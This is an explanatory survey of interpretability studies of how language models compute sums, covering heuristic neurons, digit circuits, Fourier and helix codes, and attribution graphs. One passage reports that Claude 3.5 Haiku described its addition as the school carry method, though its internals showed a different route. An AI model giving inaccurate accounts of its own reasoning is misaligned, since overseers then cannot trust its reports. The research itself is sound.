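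No current figures appear to be available for the strongest closed models in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, with or without written reasoning. Wu's percentages are for models from 2023 and can't be used to estimate what newer ones can do.

Studies of models' internals also provide little evidence on other bases. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes separate models trained on six-digit addition in different bases. Probes could perfectly read a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 after training in base 10, and by 3, 5 or 15 after training in base 15. After training in base 16, they did no better than chance. The proposed reason is that 10 and 15 are each the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor above 1 (2×5 and 3×5), while 16 is not. The training base therefore affects which properties of a number are easy to read from the model. However, these are small models built for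 one base each, and the probes do not show which remainders the models use when they add.

### What answers alone can settle

Researchers who control the training data can rule out stored answers without looking inside a model. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to give one digit of a number in a chosen base. Given 57, base 9 and the nines place, for instance, the answer is 6. They left some combinations of number and base out of the training data, and accuracy on those was 99.83%. The models can't have stored these answers, but their procedure might still fail outside the trained range, which covered numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30.

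Long random numbers serve a similar purpose in tests of commercial models, whose training data is usually secret. The training data almost certainly doesn't contain a particular sum of two random 20-digit numbers, so a model that gets many such sums right must be combining smaller pieces of knowledge, though we can't tell from its accuracy what those pieces are.

Success in an unfamiliar base is also ambiguous. A model could find 27+35 in base 9 by converting the numbers to 25 and 32, adding them in base 10, and converting the sum, 57, back to base 9 as 63. It would pass Wu's test with an addition procedure that works only in base 10 and a separate skill at conversion. This is plausible, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents evidence that Llama uses base-10 addition even for months and hours.

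Failure has more possible explanations. The model may have ignored the base, misread the notation, lost a carry, or had a suitable procedure that the prompt did not trigger. Wrong answers can narrow these down. For example, a model that consistently gives answers like 62 for 27+35 is probably treating the problem as base 10. But it could have either recalled or calculated 62, so researchers have to look at the components that produce the answer to tell which.

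## Heuristics: many small rules that together give the answer

Stolfo and colleagues traced the result of a sum to the late MLPs, but they could not tell with their method whether those layers hold stored answers, rough rules or a proper procedure. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons to find out. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a set of many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it.

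The study tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare prompts. Each prompt had two operands from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, and its answer fit in a single token. Division means whole-number division, so 45÷4 is 11. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3 8B.

In that model, three attention heads serve all four operations. They copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand, respectively, to the equals sign. From layer 16 onward, the MLPs at the equals sign turn this information into a result. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 and ranges from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons of the late MLPs one at a time and found that few matter. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the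 others to their average activations.

### How small rules add up to 158

The more active a neuron is, the more strongly it adds its fixed vector to the residual stream. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of the tokens for those results. On the prompt "226-68=", it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 172, so the model needs several such neurons together to produce the answer.

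The four rules below are a simplified example of how this can work. Neuron 12,439 follows the first, and the other three are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppose each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Rule | 158 | 148 | 168 | 153 | 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
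| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, although each rule alone allows dozens or hundreds of numbers. In the real model, many more neurons take part, and their contributions differ in size.

In a *direct heuristic*, the neuron's activity depends on both operands, and its vector favors the matching results. For example, a neuron in layer 31 responds to additions with sums of about 240 to 300, and the tokens it favors most are 254, 255, 253 and 256. In an *indirect heuristic*, the neuron responds to a single operand, and its vector often provides information for later layers instead of favoring particular results. One neuron in layer 16 responds when the first operand is small, but the numbers its vector favors most (922, 169 and 322) have no evident connection to small operands.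 The rule "the first operand is even" also depends on one operand, and it gives no information about the result until later neurons combine it with whether the second operand is even.

Direct heuristics leave part of the computation unexplained. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs input that already carries some information about the size of 226−68, and its activity pattern does not show where that information came from. The first MLP supplies some of the information it is derived from. This MLP has neurons that respond to numbers near 17 or 170, above 100, or ending in 8, so it adds such properties to each operand before attention moves it.

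### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues inspected the neurons' activity and drew up a list of rule types. A rule can concern a range, a remainder, a pattern of digits (such as a 6 in the tens place) or two equal operands. For division, it can also be a small set of unrelated results. They then used a program to compare each important neuron with each rule:

1. Record the neuron's activity for every pair of operands under one operation.
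2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activity by the score that the neuron's vector gives to the correct answer.
3. Count the prompts that fit the rule, and call this number k.
4. Take the k prompts with the highest values from the first two steps.
5. Divide the number of prompts that appear in both groups by k. The neuron matches the rule if the result is at least 0.6.

Operands from 0 to 300 give 45,451 subtractions with a non-negative result, and 4,216 of these have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron matches the rule for this range if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts have a result in the range. One neuron can match several rules. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule, and the rest had no pattern that the researchers could identify.

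The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a threshold of 0.6 is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. A neuron with no connection to the rule would score about 0.09 on the range from 150 to 180, since 9% of subtractions fit it, but about 0.50 on "the first operand is even", since half of subtractions fit that. There are also many rules to match. The remainder rules alone allow 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to an operand or to the result. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches by hand.

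The labels also depend somewhat on how the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applies the same procedure to neurons that are important for arithmetic problems in all three formats it tests: symbols, words and code. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94 to 100% of these neurons received a label in every format. But averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats.

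### Removing the neurons behind a rule

If the labels are right, removing the neurons that match a rule should mainly lower accuracy on prompts that fit the rule. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts that fit and 100 that did not, all of which Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and set the activity of the matching neurons to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts.

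Removing part of a bag of heuristics should cause only a partial loss. In the table above, removing the rule for even results leaves 158 tied with 153 and still ahead of the other three numbers. Some neurons also don't respond to some of the prompts that fit their rule, so removing them has no effect on those prompts.

A second experiment removed the neurons for several rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules that its operands and correct result satisfy, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy dropped much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules the prompt did not satisfy. The rules assigned to neurons based on their behavior across all prompts thus predict which neurons matter for a particular prompt.

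However, the comparison is biased toward the hypothesis. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is active on "226-68=", while one that responds to results between 20 and 50 is probably almost inactive, so setting it to zero has little effect. A stricter control would remove neurons that are just as active on the prompt but match no rule that applies to it.

### Why the rules fail, and how they develop

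A bag of heuristics could give a wrong answer because too few rules apply or because the rules that apply give the right number too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' combined support for the correct token was slightly lower on those prompts, which fits the second.

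This is modest evidence. The difference is small, and the researchers did not measure how support for the right answer compares with support for the wrong number the model chose, which is what determines an error. They also selected the important neurons using only prompts the model answered correctly, so the analysis could miss neurons that push the model toward wrong answers.

To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, from step 23,000, the first with reasonable arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons that already matched their final rule grew gradually. At each stage, the heuristic neurons that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt's rules brought accuracy close to zero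 at every stage. The researchers therefore found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, such as a table of stored sums, though one could have existed before step 23,000.

Pythia-6.9B is also bad at arithmetic. With operands up to 300, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the experiment used only correct answers. It does better on sums of numbers below 100, where Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) measured 77.2% accuracy in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The training history may look different in a model that can add reliably. For multiplication, Deng's *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* describes a similar progression, in which models first learn shortcuts that need few input tokens and later add more complex patterns.

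### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues propose a more orderly mechanism, in which the model solves 347+231 as three small problems, 7+1, 4+3 and 3+2, using a separate group of neurons for each digit of the result. The heuristic neurons could be parts of these groups. A neuron that responds to results from 200 to 299 detects a hundreds digit of 2, and one that responds to even results detects a property of the units digit.

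To find the groups, they gave each model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers with no carrying or borrowing. They then calculated a Fisher score for every neuron and digit position. For the units position, this score is high if the neuron behaves similarly on all sums with 7+1 in the units, such as 157+431 and 237+361, and differently on sums with other units digits. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the circuit for that position.

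The test replaced one circuit's activity with its activity from another problem. The two problems shared one operand and differed in every digit of the other. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in which only the intended digit of the answer changed.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
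| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

These models write a three-digit result as one token, so their output format doesn't require them to treat the digits separately. Changing one digit while leaving the other two intact is therefore striking, even at a success rate of about half. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the hundreds circuit raised the average probability of the intended sum from 0.23% to 45.79%.

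But the separation is far from complete. When the researchers replaced the units circuit in the same model, the probability of the original sum fell by 78.9 points. The intended answer gained 30.9 of those points, and the answer with both its tens and units digits from the other sum gained 10.6. About 30 points went to numbers in which at least one digit came from neither sum. The rates in the table are also the best of seven thresholds for each circuit. They are low for Llama 3 70B, which solved all the problems used to find its circuits.

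In Llama 3 8B, the three circuits for addition together include an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer examined, compared with 1.5% in the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues identified. The two percentages count different kinds of neurons, because a Fisher score selects neurons whose activity varies with a digit, while patching selects neurons that affect the answer. Many neurons in a digit circuit may only pass on a digit of one operand, and replacing them would also change just one digit of the result. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models handle digits separately than that they perform a separate addition at each position.

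Addition also needs carries. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units circuit's activity on 347+231 with its activity on 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry. The probability of 572, which changes only the units digit of the original answer 578, rose much more than that of 582, which also includes the carry. The carry must therefore come from outside the units circuit.

Their evidence that heuristic neurons belong to digit circuits comes from a small study of the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit and layer, which they present as preliminary. One neuron in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. Some rules do not fit a single digit's circuit. A rule for results from 150 to 180 depends on the hundreds and tens digits together. Nikankin and colleagues also found a subtraction neuron that responds to multiples of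 8 and favors 192, 384 and 288, and no single digit determines whether a number is a multiple of 8.

### Which rules appear in another study

The frequency of such exceptions helps decide between the two accounts. If heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits, many rules should concern remainders on division by 10, 5 and 2, which depend only on the last digit, and few should concern remainders on division by 3 or 7. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for both kinds of rule in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

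They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer on each sum, then used the AUROC to measure how well that contribution identified a property of the result. The AUROC is the probability that the estimated contribution is higher on a randomly chosen sum whose result has the property than on one whose result doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 or 1 means that the contribution separates the two groups almost perfectly.

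For each of the ten last digits, Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Neuron 10,677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Among divisors from 2 to 9, only 2 and 5 had neurons that passed a looser cutoff of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, with one neuron each. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, every neuron stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Many neurons also tracked the tens digit, but less cleanly. Arora and colleagues suggest these may respond to the approximate size of the sum.

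The study confirms with a different method that single neurons contribute to sums with particular properties, a finding that Arora and colleagues credit to Nikankin's group. Its list of rules for addition is also shorter and more closely tied to the decimal digits. Some of the more unusual remainder rules in the earlier work may therefore be products of its matching procedure. However, the newer study covers neither subtraction nor larger numbers, and a search for single neurons would miss a remainder that several neurons encode only in combination.

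### "Neither robust algorithms nor memorization"

Nikankin and colleagues sum up their finding as "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The evidence against memorized answers is good. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 supports the answers to thousands of different subtractions, and such a neuron would not help a model that had stored each answer as a separate fact. The model did learn its rules from training text, and the researchers call them "memorized rules", but it can apply them to problems it has never seen.

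Their case against an algorithm is weaker. A last digit and a range of ten consecutive numbers together determine a number exactly, so rules like those in the first table would always give the right answer if every neuron always followed its rule. Such a set of rules would be an unusual but robust algorithm. Llama 3 8B falls short of it because its neurons miss some prompts and give uneven support, and the model gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B do follow a definite procedure for addition, in which they rotate circular codes for the two numbers. Neurons that carry out such a procedure could look like separate heuristics when examined one by one.

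The labels cannot settle this because people chose the categories, a problem Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter test is to write down several explanations in advance, including the correct method, and see which best predicts the model's behavior. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The correct method puts both lengths on one scale and takes the difference. A heuristic alternative weighs the numbers and the units separately. In this example, 110 is the larger number, but the meter is the larger unit.

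For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct difference explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, and the two cues explained 82%. On close comparisons, where the model made most of its errors, the correct difference explained 2% and the two cues 76%. Sasaki and colleagues use "heuristic" in a stricter sense, for a cue that sometimes points to the wrong answer when used alone, whereas a rule such as "the result is even" only narrows down the candidates. No study appears to have compared a bag of heuristics, digit circuits and an exact procedure in this way for the four operations.

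Relying on correct answers limits the claim most for the weaker models. GPT-J gets 9% of subtractions right and Pythia-6.9B only 4%, so their subtraction circuits account for a small and possibly unusual share of what these models do.

The prompts also use only numbers that the model reads and writes as a single token, up to about 1,000 for the two Llama models and 520 for the other two. The model therefore cannot produce a result one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with single-digit tokens might lead to a different conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues examined such a model, Gemma 2 9B, which at the equals sign has to produce only the first digit of the result. They found a hundreds circuit that takes up 70 to 90% of the MLP neurons in the later layers, a tens circuit that shrinks after a few layers, and no units circuit.

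## Approximate size and exact digits computed in parallel

Many of the rules in the bag of heuristics concern either the size of a result, such as "between 150 and 180", or a remainder, such as "even". Researchers who study how models represent numbers have described a similar division, in which a model estimates the rough size of a sum, works out its last digit and other remainders separately, and combines the two.

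### Numbers on a line and on circles

A model can represent a number's size as a position along a line. Neighboring numbers lie close together on the line, so a little noise can make the model confuse 95 with 96. A model can also represent a number as a position on a circle, where counting up by T goes around the circle once and T is called the *period*. On a circle with period 10, consecutive numbers are 36 degrees apart, and 6, 36 and 96 all lie at 216 degrees. The position gives the last digit clearly but no information about size. A circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 5 gives the remainder on division by 5. A circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart.

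Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. The number a has the angle 2πa/T in radians, and

2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T.

A full turn leads back to the same position, so the total angle gives a + b modulo T, the remainder when a + b is divided by T. For 36 + 59 and period 10, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5.

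A rough estimate can then determine the other digits. Suppose a model estimates the sum at 92 and is wrong by at most 4. The candidates run from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. If the estimate could be wrong by 8, the candidates would run from 84 to 100, and both 85 and 95 would fit.

This method needs no separate carrying step, because the estimate already accounts for both numbers in full. Its wrong answers should have the right last digit but be too high or too low by 10.

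### The clock algorithm in small networks

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found addition by rotation in one-layer networks that learned only modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number P, as hours do on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the procedure step by step. The network turns a and b into angles and adds them. Then, for each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c. The right answer leads back exactly to the start, so it gets the highest score:

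score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

Here k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to P go around the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8+7 is 3. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so slight noise could change the result. On a second circle with k = 5, the right answer again scores 1, while 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 3 a total of 2, and no other hour gets more than 1. The networks combine several circles in this way.

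Other small networks also use circles but add by a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the "pizza" algorithm. Finding circles in a model therefore does not establish how it adds.

### Low and high frequencies in a pretrained model

Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so a language model needs to compute a sum's approximate size as well as its remainders. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024) looked for both in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly.

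The logit lens showed that the model approached the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its top prediction was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favored numbers ending in 8.

Zhou and colleagues then used a Fourier transform, which rewrites the scores for all possible answers as a sum of waves. A low-frequency wave rises and falls slowly along the number line, so it raises the scores of a broad range of numbers around the answer. A high-frequency wave raises the scores of numbers at short, regular intervals, such as every second or every tenth number. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15+93, the five largest waves together were enough to single out 108.

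To test whether the model relies on these waves, the researchers removed either the low or the high frequencies from the outputs of its attention blocks, its MLPs or both. Waves with a period below about 10.4 counted as high-frequency, including any that track the last digit. The table gives the percentage of sums the model still answered correctly.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
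|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency (size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High frequency (remainders) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors also differed. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without high frequencies in attention, its answers were about the right size but off by less than 6. This is good evidence that the model computes the approximate size and the last digit separately.

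Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate size and attention mainly works out remainders. The claim about attention is less certain. Removing high frequencies from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs carry remainders too. An attention head can also pass on a remainder that an earlier MLP worked out, so the components that this experiment shows delivering the remainders may not be the ones that compute them. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark later found five heads that take the code for the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the output.

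When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums alone, it did not develop these waves. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% when trained the same way, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings. The useful periodic codes thus come from training on ordinary text.

*Convergent Evolution* traces them partly to how often each number appears. Even a simple count of the numbers in a training text has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, developed a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes predicted the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings only at chance level, because larger variation along the same directions obscured the periodic part. *Convergent Evolution* therefore criticizes Nanda's and Zhou's groups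 for inferring from such peaks that a model has learned remainders. The criticism does not affect Zhou's removal experiment, which measured the effect on the model's answers.

Errors in other models also fit the parallel account. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a person who forgets to carry from the units column also gets an answer that is 10 too low, so these errors do not rule out the school method.

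### The helix account of GPT-J

A line and a circle together form a helix, which moves forward as it goes around. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a as a helix with several circles:

h(a) = C × B(a)
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so B(a) has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to the model's states, converts these nine numbers into a vector in the residual stream. The researchers used some judgment in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the peak at period 2 appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers but not 361.

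To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first operand, replaced the state at that operand with the fitted vector for a, and measured how much the logit of the original sum's answer rose. The table compares the helix with the model's real state and three other fits. "Nine directions" means the nine directions in which the states vary most, with no assumption about the shape the states form.

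| Task in GPT-J | Real state | Helix | Circles only | Nine directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole-number part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real state. A helix fitted to numbers in random order did not work, but one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the rest. Removing the helix's directions did about as much damage as removing the whole state. This is strong evidence that GPT-J reads the operands of a sum from a helical code. The helix's line adds little to its circles, probably because the circle with period 100 already gives the size of numbers below 100. In the last three tasks, nine unrestricted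 directions did better than the helix, so the code for numbers has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

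At some layers, the nine-number helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's state better than 27 unrestricted directions did. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted sums of a line and cosines in a, b and a + b kept roughly 75% of the performance.

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these errors arise in the final stage, where numbers 10 apart both get high scores. If failures to carry were the cause, the answers that were 10 too low should come mostly from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no link between these errors and such sums.

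A straight line fitted GPT-J's number states almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions along that line alone gave the right result for less than 20% of sums up to 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

The main gap in the account is the third stage. To rotate one angle by another, a network has to multiply cosines and sines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

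Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs do something like this but could not isolate it. The pizza algorithm shows that other methods can also combine two circles into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components only in GPT-J, which answers 80.5% of these sums correctly. The evidence for the clock algorithm is less complete for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate model at 98.0%, because they did not trace its components and the helix for a + b had a weaker effect.

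### The graph for 36+59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an attribution graph for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also found separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit, although they had not looked for circles or lines.

On the first path, features for the approximate size of the operands activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92. On the second path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, close enough to exclude 85 and 105.

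The researchers call features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" lookup table features, because each one stores an entry in an addition table. Networks of this type need such an intermediate step. A feature adds up a contribution f from each operand and becomes active if the total is positive. Its totals for four small sums are therefore related:

f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4).

A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands. Several lookup features can each detect a narrower case, and a later feature can combine them.

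The researchers tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the tens digit of the real sum and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The separation between the paths is thus clearer than the exact effect on the digits. Suppressing the approximate operands weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path, much as Zhou's frequency filters had damaged one part of the answer at a time.

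When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method taught in school. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, as the explanation states, but the graph shows an estimate of the sum's size instead of a carried 1.

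Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to calculate without such guidance. A plausible written explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached a direct answer.

### Ribbons, doughnuts and trajectories

Studies from 2026 examine the shapes more strictly. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. It compares several possible shapes for 108 quantities, such as operand digits, carries and the answer, in each model's state at the equals sign during two-digit addition and multiplication.

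In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface that combines two circles). Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix account. However, the plain helix they tested had only one circle, so the result is not evidence against a helix with four.

To test whether a shape belongs to the quantity in question or comes from a related one, they also removed the directions that encode related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the quantity's own if the evidence for it grew stronger, and as inherited otherwise. Of 1,330 cases, 81% were inherited, including every case that involved a digit of the answer or a carry. This is partly expected, because the operands' last digits determine the answer's last digit. Even so, a circle for the answer's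 last digit at the equals sign may only reflect the codes of the quantities that determine that digit.

Removing a shape's directions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for removing all the directions that a probe uses. Removing the probe's directions had the smallest effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell by 5.0 points, compared with 15.4 in GPT-J and 18.1 in Pythia. This agrees with the weaker helix result for Llama. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test, including those for a clear shape, ownership and an effect on the output. The other shapes may still be used, because a model may hold the same information in several places and Kumar and colleagues intervened on one shape at a time.

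Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a different kind of problem, in which Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the result one digit at a time, starting from the left. At each digit, the model needs the sum of the current column and the carry from the columns to its right. Wen and colleagues describe the carry with a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*:

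Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

If the model estimates Φ with some noise, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number, where a small error changes the carry. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. In the final layer, states with the same column sum formed a continuous path ordered by Φ. Pushing a state along its path changed the digit the model wrote, and states near a boundary needed a smaller push.

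This confirms that a newer model also splits a harder task into an exact part and an approximate part. Probes read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy. Combining this reading with the true carry got 96.0% of the digits right, while combining the true column sum with a carry estimated from the model's state got 90.5%. The model itself got 86.3% right. Since the estimated carry caused more errors than the probed digit, the approximate part seems to be the main source of error, as it is when GPT-J is off by 10.

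Wen and colleagues also propose correcting the clock picture. On a clock face with ten digits, 9 and 0 are neighbors, but in Qwen's final layer they are far apart. They think this is why the model's errors are usually off by one but rarely confuse 9 with 0. The finding mainly concerns the final layer, where states cluster by the digit the model is about to write, so earlier layers could still use circles. Wen and colleagues rely on probes and on a method that flattens the states into two dimensions, and they say they have not located the full circuit.

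### Rival mechanisms or levels of description

Heuristic neurons, lookup features and circles may all describe the same computation. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with period 2, cut off at a threshold. One that responds to results from 150 to 180 resembles one crest of a much longer wave. Lookup features might also supply the step missing from the helix account, because a set of features for all pairs of last digits could turn two positions on a circle into a third without multiplying cosines. Anthropic's researchers consider their graph broadly consistent with both the bag of heuristics and the clock algorithm.

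However, the accounts are not equivalent. Anthropic's researchers also found important features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. Numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on) do not recur at a fixed interval, so waves describe them poorly. A model could also use several methods at once. Sasaki and colleagues, who studied comparisons of quantities, point out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model, and that explanations like theirs are high-level descriptions that do not identify a unique algorithm.

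*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the most direct evidence that neurons and circles are parts of one mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could change the answer by swapping the part of the last token's state that encodes an operand, but this worked much less well after the MLP in layer 18. Swapping the part that encodes the sum worked almost perfectly after that MLP, so the model combines the operands there. The researchers identified 28 of the MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, that fall into groups with different periods. Each neuron responds to the sum with a certain period and writes to the circle with the same period, so a few neurons compute the sum and pass it on as positions on circles. Changing these positions changed the answer as expected, but the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, which suggests that other features also contribute.

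A further experiment could distinguish between these readings. While a model computes 36+59, researchers could replace only the period-10 part of its code for 36 with the same part from a run on 37+59, which should change the answer from 95 to 96. They would then repeat the swap while holding the heuristic neurons or lookup features at their original values. If the answer returned to 95, the period-10 part would affect it only through those components, and the accounts would describe one mechanism at different levels. If the answer remained 96, the period-10 part would also affect it in some other way.

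Researchers could test whether the model uses a lookup table or rotation by removing the feature for 6 plus 9 and checking all 100 pairs of last digits. Errors should be concentrated on sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 if the model uses a table, but should spread across many pairs if it uses rotation, because rotation uses the same few waves for all of them.

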